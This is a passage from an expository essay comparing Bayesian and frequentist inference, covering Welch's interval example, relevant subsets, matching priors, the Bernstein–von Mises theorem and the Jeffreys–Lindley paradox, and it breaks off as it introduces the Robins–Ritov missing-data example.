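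A Bayesian with a flat prior gets the same formula. The likelihood is constant for every θ within ½ of both measurements and zero elsewhere, so the posterior is uniform over a range of length 1 − r. If r is less than ½, the interval lies inside this range and has posterior probability r/(1 − r). The frequentist calculation varies the data with θ fixed, while the Bayesian one varies θ with the data fixed, but they agree because r is ancillary. Changing θ moves both measurements by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same.

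### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues recast Welch's example as a submarine rescue. The submarine is 10 metres long with a hatch at its midpoint, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the rescuers use them to estimate where the hatch is. Four statisticians each propose a 50% interval centred on the average position of the bubbles.

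- One uses the sampling distribution of the average and always reports the average plus or minus 1.46 metres.
- Another reports the stretch between the two bubbles, as in Welch's example.
- Another does the same but, if the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, trims the interval to the positions that are still possible.
- A Bayesian reports the middle half of the possible positions.

When the bubbles appear 0.5 metres apart, these intervals contain the hatch in 31%, 5%, 5% and 50% of repetitions, respectively. The trimmed interval also may not show how much the rescuers know. It runs from 1 to 1.5 metres whether the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5 or at −3.5 and 6, but it has a 5% chance of containing the hatch in the first case and certainly contains it in the second.

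Neyman compared confidence procedures by how often they exclude false values of θ. By this standard, the trimmed interval is the best of the four, and the fixed-width interval beats the Bayesian one. Morey and colleagues conclude that the rescuers cannot use confidence interval theory to decide what to believe once they have seen the bubbles, and they recommend credible intervals.

*Confidence as Forecast* offers a frequentist reply. Someone who sees bubbles 2.5 metres apart should forecast a 33% chance that the hatch lies between them, because intervals between bubbles that far apart cover the hatch 33% of the time, wherever the hatch is. In simulations scored by average squared error, always stating that the interval covers the hatch scores 0.50, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting from the distance between the bubbles scores less than 0.12. Forecasting from the width of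 the trimmed interval scores 0.17, because trimming loses information about that distance.

The same reasoning deals with another puzzle from Morey and colleagues, who point out that one 50% interval often lies inside another. If each had a 50% chance of containing the hatch, the hatch would have no chance of lying in the gap between them. In the simulations, the trimmed interval contains the hatch and the fixed-width one misses it in 8.5% of cases, and the reverse is equally common. The two procedures have the same overall success rate, but their rates differ for a given pair of bubbles. This reply preserves the frequentist interpretation by giving up the flat 50%, which the criticism targeted.

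### Is the example rigged?

Other critics have objected to the examples themselves. Replication Index's *Statistics Wars and Submarines* (2018) treats the submarine example as propaganda in a dispute that has lasted more than 80 years. Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, makes a more specific complaint about a simplified version of Welch's example, in which each of two measurements is either θ − 1 or θ + 1 with equal probability. If they differ, the estimate is their midpoint, which must be θ. If they are equal, the estimate is the common value minus 1, which is right half of the time. The estimate therefore equals θ in 75% of repetitions overall, although the rate is 100% when the measurements differ and 50% when they are equal.

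Spanos calls this example rigged because the set of possible measurements depends on θ, so the data can rule out values of θ with certainty. He also argues that the 75% is not a legitimate error probability, because calculating it involves assigning probabilities to θ. That second argument is mistaken, because with θ fixed there are four equally likely pairs of measurements, and the estimate is right for three of them.

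The problem also arises in ordinary research, though he is right that the models are unusual. Psychologists use a confidence interval for the share of the variation in an outcome that differences between groups explain. Morey and colleagues calculate the 68% interval for an experiment with three groups of ten people. If the groups are so similar that chance alone would make them at least that similar in only about a sixth of experiments, the interval runs from 0 to 0.01, which looks extremely precise. If they are slightly more similar, the interval is empty, because the procedure has rejected every possible value, including zero. This happens in 16% of experiments when the groups truly do not differ.

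A short commentary with the same title as Morey and colleagues' paper, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (2017), partly supports them but raises the possibility that the distinction between confidence and credible intervals makes no practical difference. The two intervals are identical for the mean of a normal distribution with a flat prior, but they do not agree for every quantity researchers estimate, as the example of an empty confidence interval shows.

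### Relevant subsets

Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, gave the objection a general form. Take a set A of possible datasets, such that anyone can tell from the data whether they belong to it. For a 95% interval procedure, A is a negatively biased relevant subset if, for some positive number ε,

P_θ(interval contains θ | data in A) ≤ 0.95 − ε for every θ.

If the coverage is instead at least 0.95 + ε at every θ, the subset is positively biased. The condition "for every θ" matters because we can then tell that the stated level is wrong for these data without knowing θ.

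The definition has a betting interpretation. Suppose someone offers even odds on Welch's 50% interval, and a gambler bets one dollar that the interval misses θ whenever the measurements are less than ½ apart. The gambler wins two thirds of these bets and gains about 33 cents per bet on average, whatever θ is.

Suppose physicists measure a quantity μ that cannot be negative, such as a mass. The measurement x has a normal error with known standard deviation σ, so x can be negative. The most powerful 95% upper limit for μ is x + 1.64σ. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets* (Cousins, 2011) shows that, for some subsets of the possible measurements, this limit's coverage is below 95% whatever the value of μ. One such subset is the measurements below 0, where coverage is never above 90%. If μ is 0, half of all experiments give a negative x, and the 5% in which the limit is wrong all fall in that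 half, so coverage there is 90%. Coverage for negative x is 68% if μ is σ, and zero if μ is 1.64σ or more. Some physicists responded by replacing negative measurements with 0 before calculating the limit.

Even the standard t interval for a mean has positively biased relevant subsets, but Robinson (1976) proved that it has no negatively biased ones, so a gambler cannot profit at every parameter value by betting that its stated level is too high. This protection can disappear if the analyst ignores part of the data. Morey and colleagues imagine a professor who randomly splits measurements from 50 people into two halves. A student's 95% interval from one half is 52 ± 2, and the professor's interval from the other is 53 ± 4. The student wants to give the narrower interval more weight, but the professor replies that the halves must count equally because the mean of all 50 people is 52.5.

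The student's half happened to vary less. For normal data, among all splits in which one interval is half as wide as the other, the narrower interval contains the true mean about 80% of the time and the wider one about 99%, whatever the mean and standard deviation are.

### Why a proper prior rules them out

Robinson (1979), in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures*, set out systematic definitions of such properties. Bayesian intervals have an advantage here, provided that the prior has a total probability of 1. Suppose that a 95% credible interval C(X) had a negatively biased relevant subset A, with coverage of at most 94% at every θ when the data fall in A. Averaging over the prior would give

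P(θ in C(X) and X in A) ≤ 0.94 × P(X in A).

But for each dataset x in A, θ lies in C(x) with posterior probability 0.95. Averaging over the datasets in A gives

P(θ in C(X) and X in A) = 0.95 × P(X in A).

The two statements cannot both be true if A has positive probability, so no such subset exists. The same argument rules out positively biased subsets. The argument fails for a flat prior over the whole number line, because the averages can be infinite. The t interval is a credible interval under a prior of this kind, which is why it can have positively biased subsets.

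The result does not guarantee good coverage at each value of θ. With the N(0, 1) prior, the credible interval for a normal mean contained θ in only 41% of repetitions when θ was 3. A gambler who knew that θ was 3 could profit by betting against the interval, but one who always bet against it would lose when θ was near 0.

### Choosing the repetitions

Frequentists can avoid the objection by considering only repetitions that resemble the observed data. Fisher thought that if we can recognise a subset of cases with a different success rate, we should use the rate in that subset. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, similarly say that the repetitions must match the particular data under analysis. In a regression, for example, they would assess the estimates using only repetitions with the observed values of the explanatory variables, even if those values vary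 by chance from study to study.

In Welch's example, this means conditioning on r. The middle half of the possible values of θ is then a 50% interval, given by the midpoint of the measurements plus or minus (1 − r)/4. For every r and every θ, this interval contains θ in 50% of the repetitions with that r. It extends 0.225 on each side of the midpoint if r is 0.1, but only 0.05 if r is 0.8. Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, shows that the agreement with a flat prior extends to any number of measurements whose errors have a known distribution, if we condition on the pattern of differences between them.

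### A test with conditional error rates

In 1994 James Berger, Lawrence Brown and Robert Wolpert developed the same idea for hypothesis tests. Suppose, for example, that a coin's chance of heads, θ, is either 0.25 or 0.75, and that we flip it eleven times. We reject θ = 0.25 if there are more heads than tails, and θ = 0.75 otherwise. By symmetry, the test is wrong in 3.4% of repetitions whichever hypothesis is true.

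Suppose a coin's chance of heads, θ, is either 0.25 or 0.75, and a test chooses 0.75 if most of 11 tosses are heads and 0.25 otherwise. A researcher would report the same 3.4% error rate after 6 heads as after 11, although the likelihood ratio is 3 for 6 heads and 177,147 for 11. We can account for this difference by conditioning on how uneven the split is, regardless of which side won. The split is ancillary because it has the same distribution under both hypotheses. If θ is 0.25, the chance of 6 heads and 5 tails is 2.7%, and the chance of 5 heads and 6 tails is 8.0%. So among repetitions with a 6-to-5 split, the test is wrong a quarter of the time.

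| Split of the eleven flips | Share of repetitions | Error rate given the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 10.7% | 25% |
| 7 to 4 | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 to 3 | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 to 2 or more uneven | 45.5% | less than 0.05% |

These error rates average to 3.4%, so the overall guarantee still holds. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, each error rate is also the posterior probability of the rejected hypothesis. After 6 heads and 5 tails, for example, the likelihood ratio is 3, so θ = 0.25 has a posterior probability of one quarter.

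Berger, Brown and Wolpert showed that this agreement holds for any two hypotheses that each completely specify the distribution of the data. When the problem is not symmetric, their method pairs each outcome that favours one hypothesis with an equally extreme outcome that favours the other. It sometimes also needs a middle region in which the test makes no decision.

### What conditioning costs

Conditioning usually makes a procedure look worse on average. Welch used his example to argue against conditioning, because other procedures exclude false values more often than the conditional one does. The four procedures in the table below all have 50% coverage in his example. Fraser derives the one with the shortest average length. It reports every possible value of θ when r is above 0.29 and an empty interval otherwise.

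| Procedure | Average length | Includes a false value 0.25 from θ | Coverage at r = 0.1 | Coverage at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger measurement | 0.33 | 38% | 11% | 100% |
| The same, trimmed to possible values | 0.25 | 25% | 11% | 100% |
| Shortest on average | 0.24 | 21% | 0% | 100% |
| Middle half of possible values | 0.33 | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The shorter procedures save length by covering θ when a short interval is enough. When r is large, only a short range of θ values is possible, so a short interval can cover all of it. These procedures give up coverage when r is small and an interval would have to be long.

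Fraser criticizes this trade using Cox's example of two measuring instruments, one 100 times as precise as the other. If the precise instrument has standard deviation σ, the conditional 95% intervals are ±1.96σ for the precise instrument and ±196σ for the imprecise one, with an average length of 198σ. Using ±5σ and ±164σ instead still gives 95% coverage overall and reduces the average length to 169σ. Fraser imagines a consultant who advertises these shorter average intervals. Clients with the precise instrument get intervals much longer than they need, while clients with the imprecise one get intervals labeled 95% that are right only 90% of the time.

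A client who wants to know about a single measurement has good reason to reject this service. The factory with two gauges had no such reason, because it cared about the total cost of its mistakes and detected more drifts without conditioning. The power lost by conditioning matters only to someone whose results are pooled in this way.

It can also be unclear what to condition on. In Evans's two-by-two table, the row and the column were each ancillary, and conditioning on one gave a different error rate from conditioning on the other for the same data. Reid and Cox acknowledge that statisticians settle such cases with "somewhat ad hoc criteria". Conditioning on more features does not solve the problem, because if we condition on all the data, the interval either contains θ or does not, so its coverage is 1 or 0.

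Many problems have no suitable ancillary. In the physics example, the chance that x is negative depends on μ, and so does the coverage when x is negative, which can be anything from 0% to 90%. A physicist with a negative measurement knows that 95% is too high but cannot replace it with another number without a prior for μ. *Confidence as Forecast* recommends the stated level as the default when no feature of the data gives the same conditional coverage at every θ. Here that would mean forecasting 95% when the coverage given a negative x is at most 90%.

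### Neyman's answer

Neyman did not apply the 50% to individual intervals, so he would not have tried to correct it. Morey and colleagues quote a 1941 paper in which he says that we "*decide* to behave as if we actually knew" that θ is in the interval. On this view, the reasoning ends with the derivation of the procedure, and using it on a dataset involves no belief about θ.

In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) describes statistics as providing rules for adjusting our actions to what we observe, where a good rule is one that succeeds often. He calls this "inductive behavior", in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning". His examples of stable frequencies include loaded dice and insurance companies' mortality tables.

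Fisher also used frequencies but interpreted them differently. According to Reid and Cox, he thought of the data as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population and insisted that he did not mean a long series of repetitions. A scientist can define such a population to fit the case being studied, for instance by including only pairs of measurements 0.1 apart. Neyman's repetitions follow from the procedure, so they include pairs at every distance that could occur.

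Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, try to connect the long run with the individual case. They accept that rejecting hypotheses with low p-values leads to few errors over time, but they think a low p-value is also evidence in the specific case, because a less discordant result would very probably have occurred if the null hypothesis were true. They add that the p-value must be "properly computed", with error probabilities relevant to the case. This condition matters in Welch's example, where 50% is a correct error rate but is little help in interpreting two measurements 0.1 apart.

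Neyman's position is consistent, and these examples don't refute it, since the procedures do have the coverage he claimed. But his position gives the rescuers no reason to trust one interval more than another. Even people who care only about the long run can have reason to use r. Suppose a rescue service handles many lost submarines and can search further before dropping the line. It will save more crews if it searches further when the bubbles are close together and drops the line at once when they are far apart.

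## When do Bayesian and frequentist methods give the same answer?

In Welch's example, a frequentist who conditioned on the distance between the measurements reported the same 50% interval as a Bayesian with a flat prior. Such agreement is common. It is exact in a few standard models and improves with sample size in many others. But when researchers test whether a parameter has one exact value, the two methods can disagree more as the sample grows.

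### Exact agreement

Suppose that n measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ, and that the researcher fixed n in advance. The sample mean x̄ has a N(θ, σ²/n) distribution, so the likelihood is proportional to

exp(−n(x̄ − θ)²/(2σ²)).

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to the same expression. It depends only on the squared difference between x̄ and θ, so it is the same normal curve whether we hold θ or x̄ fixed. Its standard deviation is σ/√n, both for x̄ around θ over repeated samples and for θ around x̄ given the data. The interval x̄ ± 1.96σ/√n therefore has 95% coverage at every θ and 95% posterior probability for every dataset.

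The two methods also agree on one-sided tests. To test θ ≤ 0 against θ > 0, a frequentist calculates the probability of a sample mean of at least x̄ when θ is 0. This is 1 − Φ(√n x̄/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a N(0, 1) variable is below z. The posterior probability that θ ≤ 0 is Φ(−√n x̄/σ), which is the same number because the normal curve is symmetric. If 25 measurements with σ = 1 have a mean of 0.4, both probabilities are 0.023. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, calls this match a mathematical curiosity rather than something fundamental.

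*On the behavior of Bayesian credible intervals* shows that if a measurement is θ plus an error with a known distribution, normal or not, the error has the same distribution given θ as it has given the measurement under a flat prior on θ.

When σ is unknown as well as the mean μ, frequentists use the t interval, which replaces σ with the sample standard deviation s. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, shows that the prior 1/σ reproduces this interval exactly. Under that prior, the posterior distribution of √n(μ − x̄)/s is Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is also its sampling distribution. Intervals for σ match as well. Jeffreys' general rule gives the prior 1/σ² instead, and the resulting 95% credible intervals contain the true mean 92% of the time with five measurements and 80% with two. Jeffreys recommended other priors for such problems.

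The prior 1/σ works because it is the right-Haar prior for this model. Each measurement is μ + σz, where z is a standardized error. Replacing z by a + bz turns the measurement into (μ + σa) + σbz, so μ changes to μ + σa and σ changes to σb. The right-Haar prior is the one that gives any set of parameter values the same weight before and after every such change. Ghosh and two colleagues proved in 2000 that it gives exact agreement for the location μ and for the scale σ in every model of this form. For two correlated normal measurements, *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* (2008) compares a family of priors and finds that credible limits for the correlation have exact coverage only with the right-Haar prior.

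Coin flips have no such structure, but some priors still reproduce the frequentist answers. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the one-sided p-value under the twelve-flip plan, 0.073, equals the posterior probability that θ ≤ 0.5 under the prior 1/θ. Matching the p-value under the three-tail plan, 0.033, requires the prior 1/(θ(1−θ)). A Bayesian who matches the frequentist must therefore change the prior with the plan. Even within one plan, a single prior may not be enough. The confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.95 is the standard Clopper–Pearson interval. The formulas for its ends in Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, imply that the lower end is a posterior limit under the prior 1/θ and the upper end is a posterior limit under the prior 1/(1−θ).

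The match in the normal case also depends on the sampling plan. Walley points out that it fails if the sample size may depend on the observations. In the earlier example of 100 measurements with z = 2.1, the flat-prior probability that θ ≤ 0 is 0.018, and so is the one-sided p-value if the researcher planned from the start to stop at 100. If the plan allowed a second test, the p-value would be higher but the posterior would be the same.

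### Matching priors

Outside these models, statisticians look for priors whose credible intervals have nearly the right coverage. Welch and Peers began this work in 1963. They studied one-sided limits, such as the value that θ lies below with posterior probability 0.95, and asked how quickly the coverage of such a limit approaches 95% as the sample size grows.

*Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic* (2015) gives the rates at which coverage error shrinks as the sample size n grows. For limits from the simplest normal approximation, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. With a prior that meets the Welch–Peers condition, the error shrinks like 1/n, so the same increase in data quarters it. Some problems have a prior for which the error shrinks like 1/n^(3/2).

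In smooth models with one parameter, only Jeffreys' prior meets the condition. Ghosh argues for this informally by measuring θ on a scale φ where the estimate has nearly the same standard error everywhere. On that scale the problem resembles estimating a normal mean, so a flat prior for φ nearly matches. Converted back to θ, the flat prior becomes proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is Jeffreys' prior. Jeffreys' prior violates the likelihood principle, so matching priors can too.

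Two-sided credible intervals match their frequentist coverage more closely than one-sided limits do. Berger describes an "astonishing" result of John Hartigan's. If a credible interval leaves equal probability beyond each end, its coverage error shrinks like 1/n for essentially any prior that gives weight to every θ, because the errors at the two ends largely cancel.

Suppose n components have exponentially distributed lifetimes with unknown failure rate λ, and the lifetimes add up to S. Because this is a scale model, the prior 1/λ makes Bayesian and frequentist intervals for λ agree exactly. A flat prior for λ makes large failure rates too probable, so the intervals differ.

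| Components | Coverage of 95% upper limit | Coverage of 95% lower limit | Coverage of 90% interval between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.3% | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 95.9% | 93.8% | 89.8% |

With ten times the data, the errors of the one-sided limits fall by a factor of 2.5 to 4, while the error of the interval falls by a factor of ten.

Bayesian and frequentist methods can match exactly for coin flips in some cases, but the priors required are strange. *Existence of matching priors on compact spaces* (2020) gives an example where the matching prior puts all its probability on four values of θ.

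### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

With enough data, the prior stops mattering in many problems. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, with variance 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information from one observation.

As n grows, the likelihood narrows to a peak around θ̂ with width proportional to 1/√n, and its logarithm becomes close to a parabola. The prior hardly changes across this narrow range, so it acts as a constant and cancels. Over repeated samples, θ̂ is approximately normal around θ with variance 1/(nI). This is nearly the case of a normal mean with a flat prior, so a 95% credible interval has about 95% coverage.

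With a N(0, 1) prior on a normal mean, the coverage of the 95% credible interval approaches 95% as measurements accumulate. When θ = 3, the interval covers θ in only 41% of repetitions with one measurement, 86% with ten, and 94% with a hundred.

The theorem requires the model to be right and the number of parameters to stay fixed. The likelihood must vary smoothly with θ, and the Fisher information must be positive. It must be possible, with enough data, to distinguish the true θ from every other value. The true θ must not lie at the edge of its range, and the prior density must be continuous and positive near the true θ.

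None of this determines how much data is enough. The next table gives the coverage of two 95% intervals for a coin's probability of heads. The Wald interval, the usual textbook one, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, so it relies directly on the normal approximation. The other is the equal-tailed credible interval from Jeffreys' prior.

| Flips | Wald, θ = 0.5 | Jeffreys, θ = 0.5 | Wald, θ = 0.05 | Jeffreys, θ = 0.05 |
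|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 97.9% | 40.0% | 98.8% |
| 30 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 87.7% | 93.5% |

The Wald interval does badly when θ is near 0 because the distribution of the count is still lopsided. Brown and colleagues found that at θ = 0.005 its coverage is 94.5% with 591 flips and 79.2% with 592. They recommend the Jeffreys interval or Edwin Wilson's similar one for samples of 40 or fewer. They argue for the Jeffreys interval mainly on the basis of its coverage and length, so a frequentist can use it without believing the prior.

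The Jeffreys interval's coverage is above the stated level for some values of θ and below it for others. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, object to judging the interval by its average coverage over θ, because θ has one fixed value and is not drawn from a distribution. Where strict coverage matters, they recommend intervals such as Clopper–Pearson's, whose coverage never falls below the stated level.

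### Where large samples don't help

Each condition of the theorem can fail in practice. *On Bayesian credible sets in restricted parameter space problems* (2012) studies the natural prior for a parameter like the physicists' μ, which cannot be negative. This is a right-Haar prior cut off at the boundary. For a normal measurement it is flat over μ ≥ 0, so the posterior is the part of a normal curve to the right of 0. If the true value of μ is 0, an equal-tailed 95% interval never contains it, because 2.5% of the posterior probability always lies between 0 and the interval's lower end. The shortest 95% interval contains 0 in 95.2% of repetitions. These coverage rates, 0% and 95.2%, are the same for every n, because more data narrows the curve without changing how it is cut off.

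The number of parameters can also grow with the data. In an example from Ghosh, each pair of measurements has its own unknown mean, and Jeffreys' prior gives an estimate of the shared variance that converges to half the true value.

If the model is wrong, the posterior may still become normal, but with the wrong width. Suppose again that coin flips come in identical pairs and the analyst treats them as independent. The variance of θ̂ is then twice what the model implies, so a 95% credible interval covers θ only about 83% of the time, however many flips are observed. The usual confidence interval has the same coverage, so the two methods agree, but both fall short of 95%.

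Walley doubts that large-sample results are relevant to finite samples. The table of coin flips partly supports him, since a hundred flips are plenty when θ is 0.5 but too few for the Wald interval when θ is 0.05.

### Decisions and the complete class theorem

Decision theory also connects the two schools. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a theory in which a statistician chooses a rule for turning data into an action, and each action has a loss that depends on θ. The risk of a rule at a given θ is its average loss over repeated samples. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low at every θ and lower at some θ. A Bayes rule is one that minimizes average risk under some prior. Wald's complete class theorem is that, under regularity conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules.

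We can see why an admissible rule is a Bayes rule when θ has only two possible values, such as 0.5 and 0.75 for a coin. We can plot each rule as a point, with its error rate at θ = 0.5 on one axis and its error rate at θ = 0.75 on the other. A statistician can achieve any point on the line segment between two rules by choosing between them at random, so the achievable points form a region without dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of this region. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole region lies on one side of the line. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and no rule has a smaller weighted average of the two error rates than the admissible rule. The admissible rule is therefore a Bayes rule when the weights are used as prior probabilities.

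The rule of calling the coin biased after ten or more heads in twelve flips is an example. The likelihood ratio in favour of a 0.75 chance of heads over a fair coin is 4.8 after nine heads and 14.4 after ten. A Bayesian would therefore use this rule if they thought both errors equally bad and, beforehand, a fair coin between 4.8 and 14.4 times as probable as a biased one.

Each 5% test is admissible, but a person who always tests at 5% acts as if their prior opinion of the coin depended on how many flips they planned. With twelve flips, the lowest cutoff that keeps the Type I error rate at or below 5% is ten heads. With a hundred flips, it is 59 heads, although that result is about 90 times as probable under the fair coin as under the biased one. To use that cutoff, a Bayesian who thought both errors equally bad would have to believe beforehand that the biased coin was between 90 and 269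 times as probable as the fair one.

The same thing happens with a well-known estimator. Suppose we want to estimate θ from n flips and the loss is the squared error. The estimate (X + a)/(n + 2a), where X is the number of heads, is the posterior mean under a Beta(a, a) prior. Adding its variance to its squared bias gives the risk

[a² + (n − 4a²)θ(1−θ)]/(n + 2a)².

If a = √n/2, the term with θ vanishes and the risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²) for every θ. This makes the estimator minimax, meaning that no other estimator has a smaller maximum risk. An estimator with a smaller maximum risk would have lower risk at every θ, so its average risk under the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior would also be lower, which is impossible because the Bayes rule has the lowest average risk under that prior.

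With 100 flips, the prior is Beta(5, 5), and the minimax estimator is (X + 5)/110, which has a risk of 0.00207 for every θ. The sample proportion has risk θ(1−θ)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 when θ = 0.5. The minimax estimator has lower risk only when θ is between 0.29 and 0.71. At θ = 0.05, its risk is more than four times that of the sample proportion.

A Bayesian who held the Beta(5, 5) prior as an opinion would use it for any number of flips. The minimax statistician uses Beta(3.5, 3.5) for fifty flips and Beta(5, 5) for a hundred, even if the coin is the same. The minimax estimator therefore violates the likelihood principle, because it depends on the planned n as well as the heads and tails observed. If the plan were to flip until the third tail, n would not be fixed, and the statistician would have to work out a new estimator from the risks under that plan. Wald's theorem assigns a prior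 to each admissible rule, but it allows the same person to use different priors for different designs.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The sharpest disagreement in large samples is about whether a parameter equals one exact value. Harold Jeffreys described it in 1939, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957. Take n normal measurements with known σ, test θ = 0, and use the same kind of prior as for the experimenter who stopped at z = 1.96, with some probability on exactly 0 and the rest spread over a N(0, σ²) distribution. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, give the Bayes factor in favour of the null, the inverse of the one used there,

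√(n + 1) × exp(−nz²/(2(n + 1))).

If z stays at 1.96, the two-sided p-value is always 0.05. The exponential hardly changes once n is large, but the square root keeps growing.

| Measurements | Sample mean when z = 1.96 | Bayes factor for the null when z = 1.96 | z at which the Bayes factor is 1 | Two-sided p-value at that z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.58 | 1.62 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 1.5 | 2.16 | 0.031 |
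| 10,000 | 0.02σ | 14.7 | 3.04 | 0.0024 |

With 10,000 measurements, a frequentist test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis, while the Bayes factor favours it by almost 15 to 1. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) cites a test for extrasensory perception in which the Bayes factor supported the null by 12 to 1, although the p-value was only 0.003.

This happens because the alternative spreads its probability over a much wider range of results than the null does. Let σ = 1 and n = 10,000. If θ is 0, the sample mean has standard deviation 0.01, and its probability density at 0.0196 is 5.8. Under the alternative, the sample mean could be almost anywhere between −2 and 2, so its density at 0.0196 is only 0.4. The result is somewhat surprising under the null, but it is far less likely under the alternative.

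The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply because the prior has a lump of probability at exactly 0, while the theorem requires a continuous density near the true value. The prior's width therefore keeps its influence however much data there is. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, shows that the Bayes factor for the null is roughly

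(τ/σ_tot) × exp(−z²/2),

where τ is the width of the prior under the alternative and σ_tot = σ/√n is the standard error. M. S. Bartlett pointed out in 1957 that Lindley had left out this width. If we reduce τ from σ to 0.1σ in the example with 10,000 measurements, the Bayes factor drops from 14.7 to 1.5. If we let τ grow without limit, it favours the null without limit, whatever z is. The flat prior that gave perfect agreement for intervals is therefore useless here, and Robert reads the paradox partly as a warning against such priors in tests.

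### What each side makes of it

Many Bayesians conclude that p-values exaggerate the evidence against a null hypothesis, and not only in large samples. Berger and Sellke gave the two hypotheses equal prior probability and looked for the prior under the alternative that minimizes the null's posterior probability. At p = 0.05, that probability is at least 0.128 for any prior under the alternative, and at least 0.29 if the prior is symmetric around the null value and never increases away from it.

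They also put the point in terms of frequencies, using the example of an astronomer who has recorded many tests, half of them of true nulls. Among the tests with z between 1.96 and 2, at least 22% of the nulls are true, assuming that the real effects are spread symmetrically around the null value. The usual 5% is a different frequency, the share of true nulls that give a z of at least 1.96 in either direction. Berger and Sellke trace the gap to the p-value's use of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. A z of exactly 1.96 is weaker evidence against the null than a report that z was at least 1.96, because that report allows for much larger values, such as 5.

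A frequentist can reply that the significance level need not be 5% at every sample size. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) also notes that the cutoff cannot stay a fixed multiple of the standard error as n grows. But a higher cutoff makes small effects harder to detect. If θ is really 0.02σ, the 5% test with 10,000 measurements detects it 52% of the time, while a test that rejects when the Bayes factor favours the alternative detects it 15% of the time. Whether the lower detection rate is a problem depends on whether an effect of 0.02σ matters. A 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 0 to 0.04σ, shows both that the effect may be real and that it is small.

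Others attribute the conflict to the exact null hypothesis. The conflict in this example disappears if the question is whether θ is within 0.05σ of 0. The sample mean is inside that range, so a frequentist has no grounds to reject the hypothesis, and a Bayesian with a flat prior gives it a posterior probability of 99.9%. Berger noted in 2003 that the two schools disagree mainly about precise hypotheses and often report similar numbers for one-sided ones. Berger and Sellke reply that an exact null is often a good approximation to a narrow range. The approximation requires a range that is small compared with σ/√n, so the range must be very narrow when the sample is very large.

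Cousins explains that particle physicists often seriously believe a null hypothesis, such as the absence of a new force, to a precision far beyond what they can measure. They usually require z = 5 before they claim a discovery. At that level, a Bayesian test would favor the null only if the prior were more than about 270,000 times as wide as the standard error. Cousins finds realistic cases in which a Bayesian test can favor the null despite a z of up to about 4. He also reports that statisticians have not agreed on how to resolve this conflict, known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

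*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) objects that z cannot stay at 1.96 as n increases, because it grows without limit if θ is not 0. This is true of a single study that keeps growing, but the paradox requires only two studies of different sizes that both happen to give z = 1.96.

*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) removes the conflict by using priors that are completely indifferent to the sample size, so that the Bayes factor no longer depends on n. Simply setting the prior's width equal to the standard error has a similar effect. At z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null is then 0.54 whether there are 100 measurements or 10,000. But a prior that narrows as the researcher plans more measurements does not represent an opinion about θ, and using one violates the likelihood principle, as using the minimax estimator does.

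## When does obeying the likelihood principle cost long-run reliability?

With one unknown parameter, a Bayesian who keeps the prior independent of the design usually loses little long-run reliability, because a wider prior or more data restores coverage. In models with thousands of unknown parameters, both remedies may fail. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example in 1997.

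### A survey with missing test results

Suppose a health agency wants to estimate ψ, the proportion of a town's residents who would test positive for an infection. It draws n residents at random and records many characteristics of each, such as age, job and address. The test is expensive, so the agency tests a resident with characteristics x only with probability π(x). (π is a selection probability, not a prior.) The agency chooses these probabilities and never sets one below some positive number δ. For resident i, Xᵢ denotes the characteristics, Rᵢ is 1 if the agency tests the resident and 0 if not, and Yᵢ is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one.

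Each combination of characteristics is a type, and θ(x) is the proportion of type x who would test positive. Every type has its own unknown θ(x), and ψ is the average of θ(x) over the town. Thirty yes-or-no characteristics give more than a billion types. If these are equally common, 10,000 residents will probably include no two of the same type. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, suggest imagining 100,000 characteristics and only 1,000 people.

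The likelihood is

∏ π(Xᵢ)^Rᵢ (1−π(Xᵢ))^(1−Rᵢ) × ∏ θ(Xᵢ)^(RᵢYᵢ) (1−θ(Xᵢ))^(Rᵢ(1−Yᵢ)).

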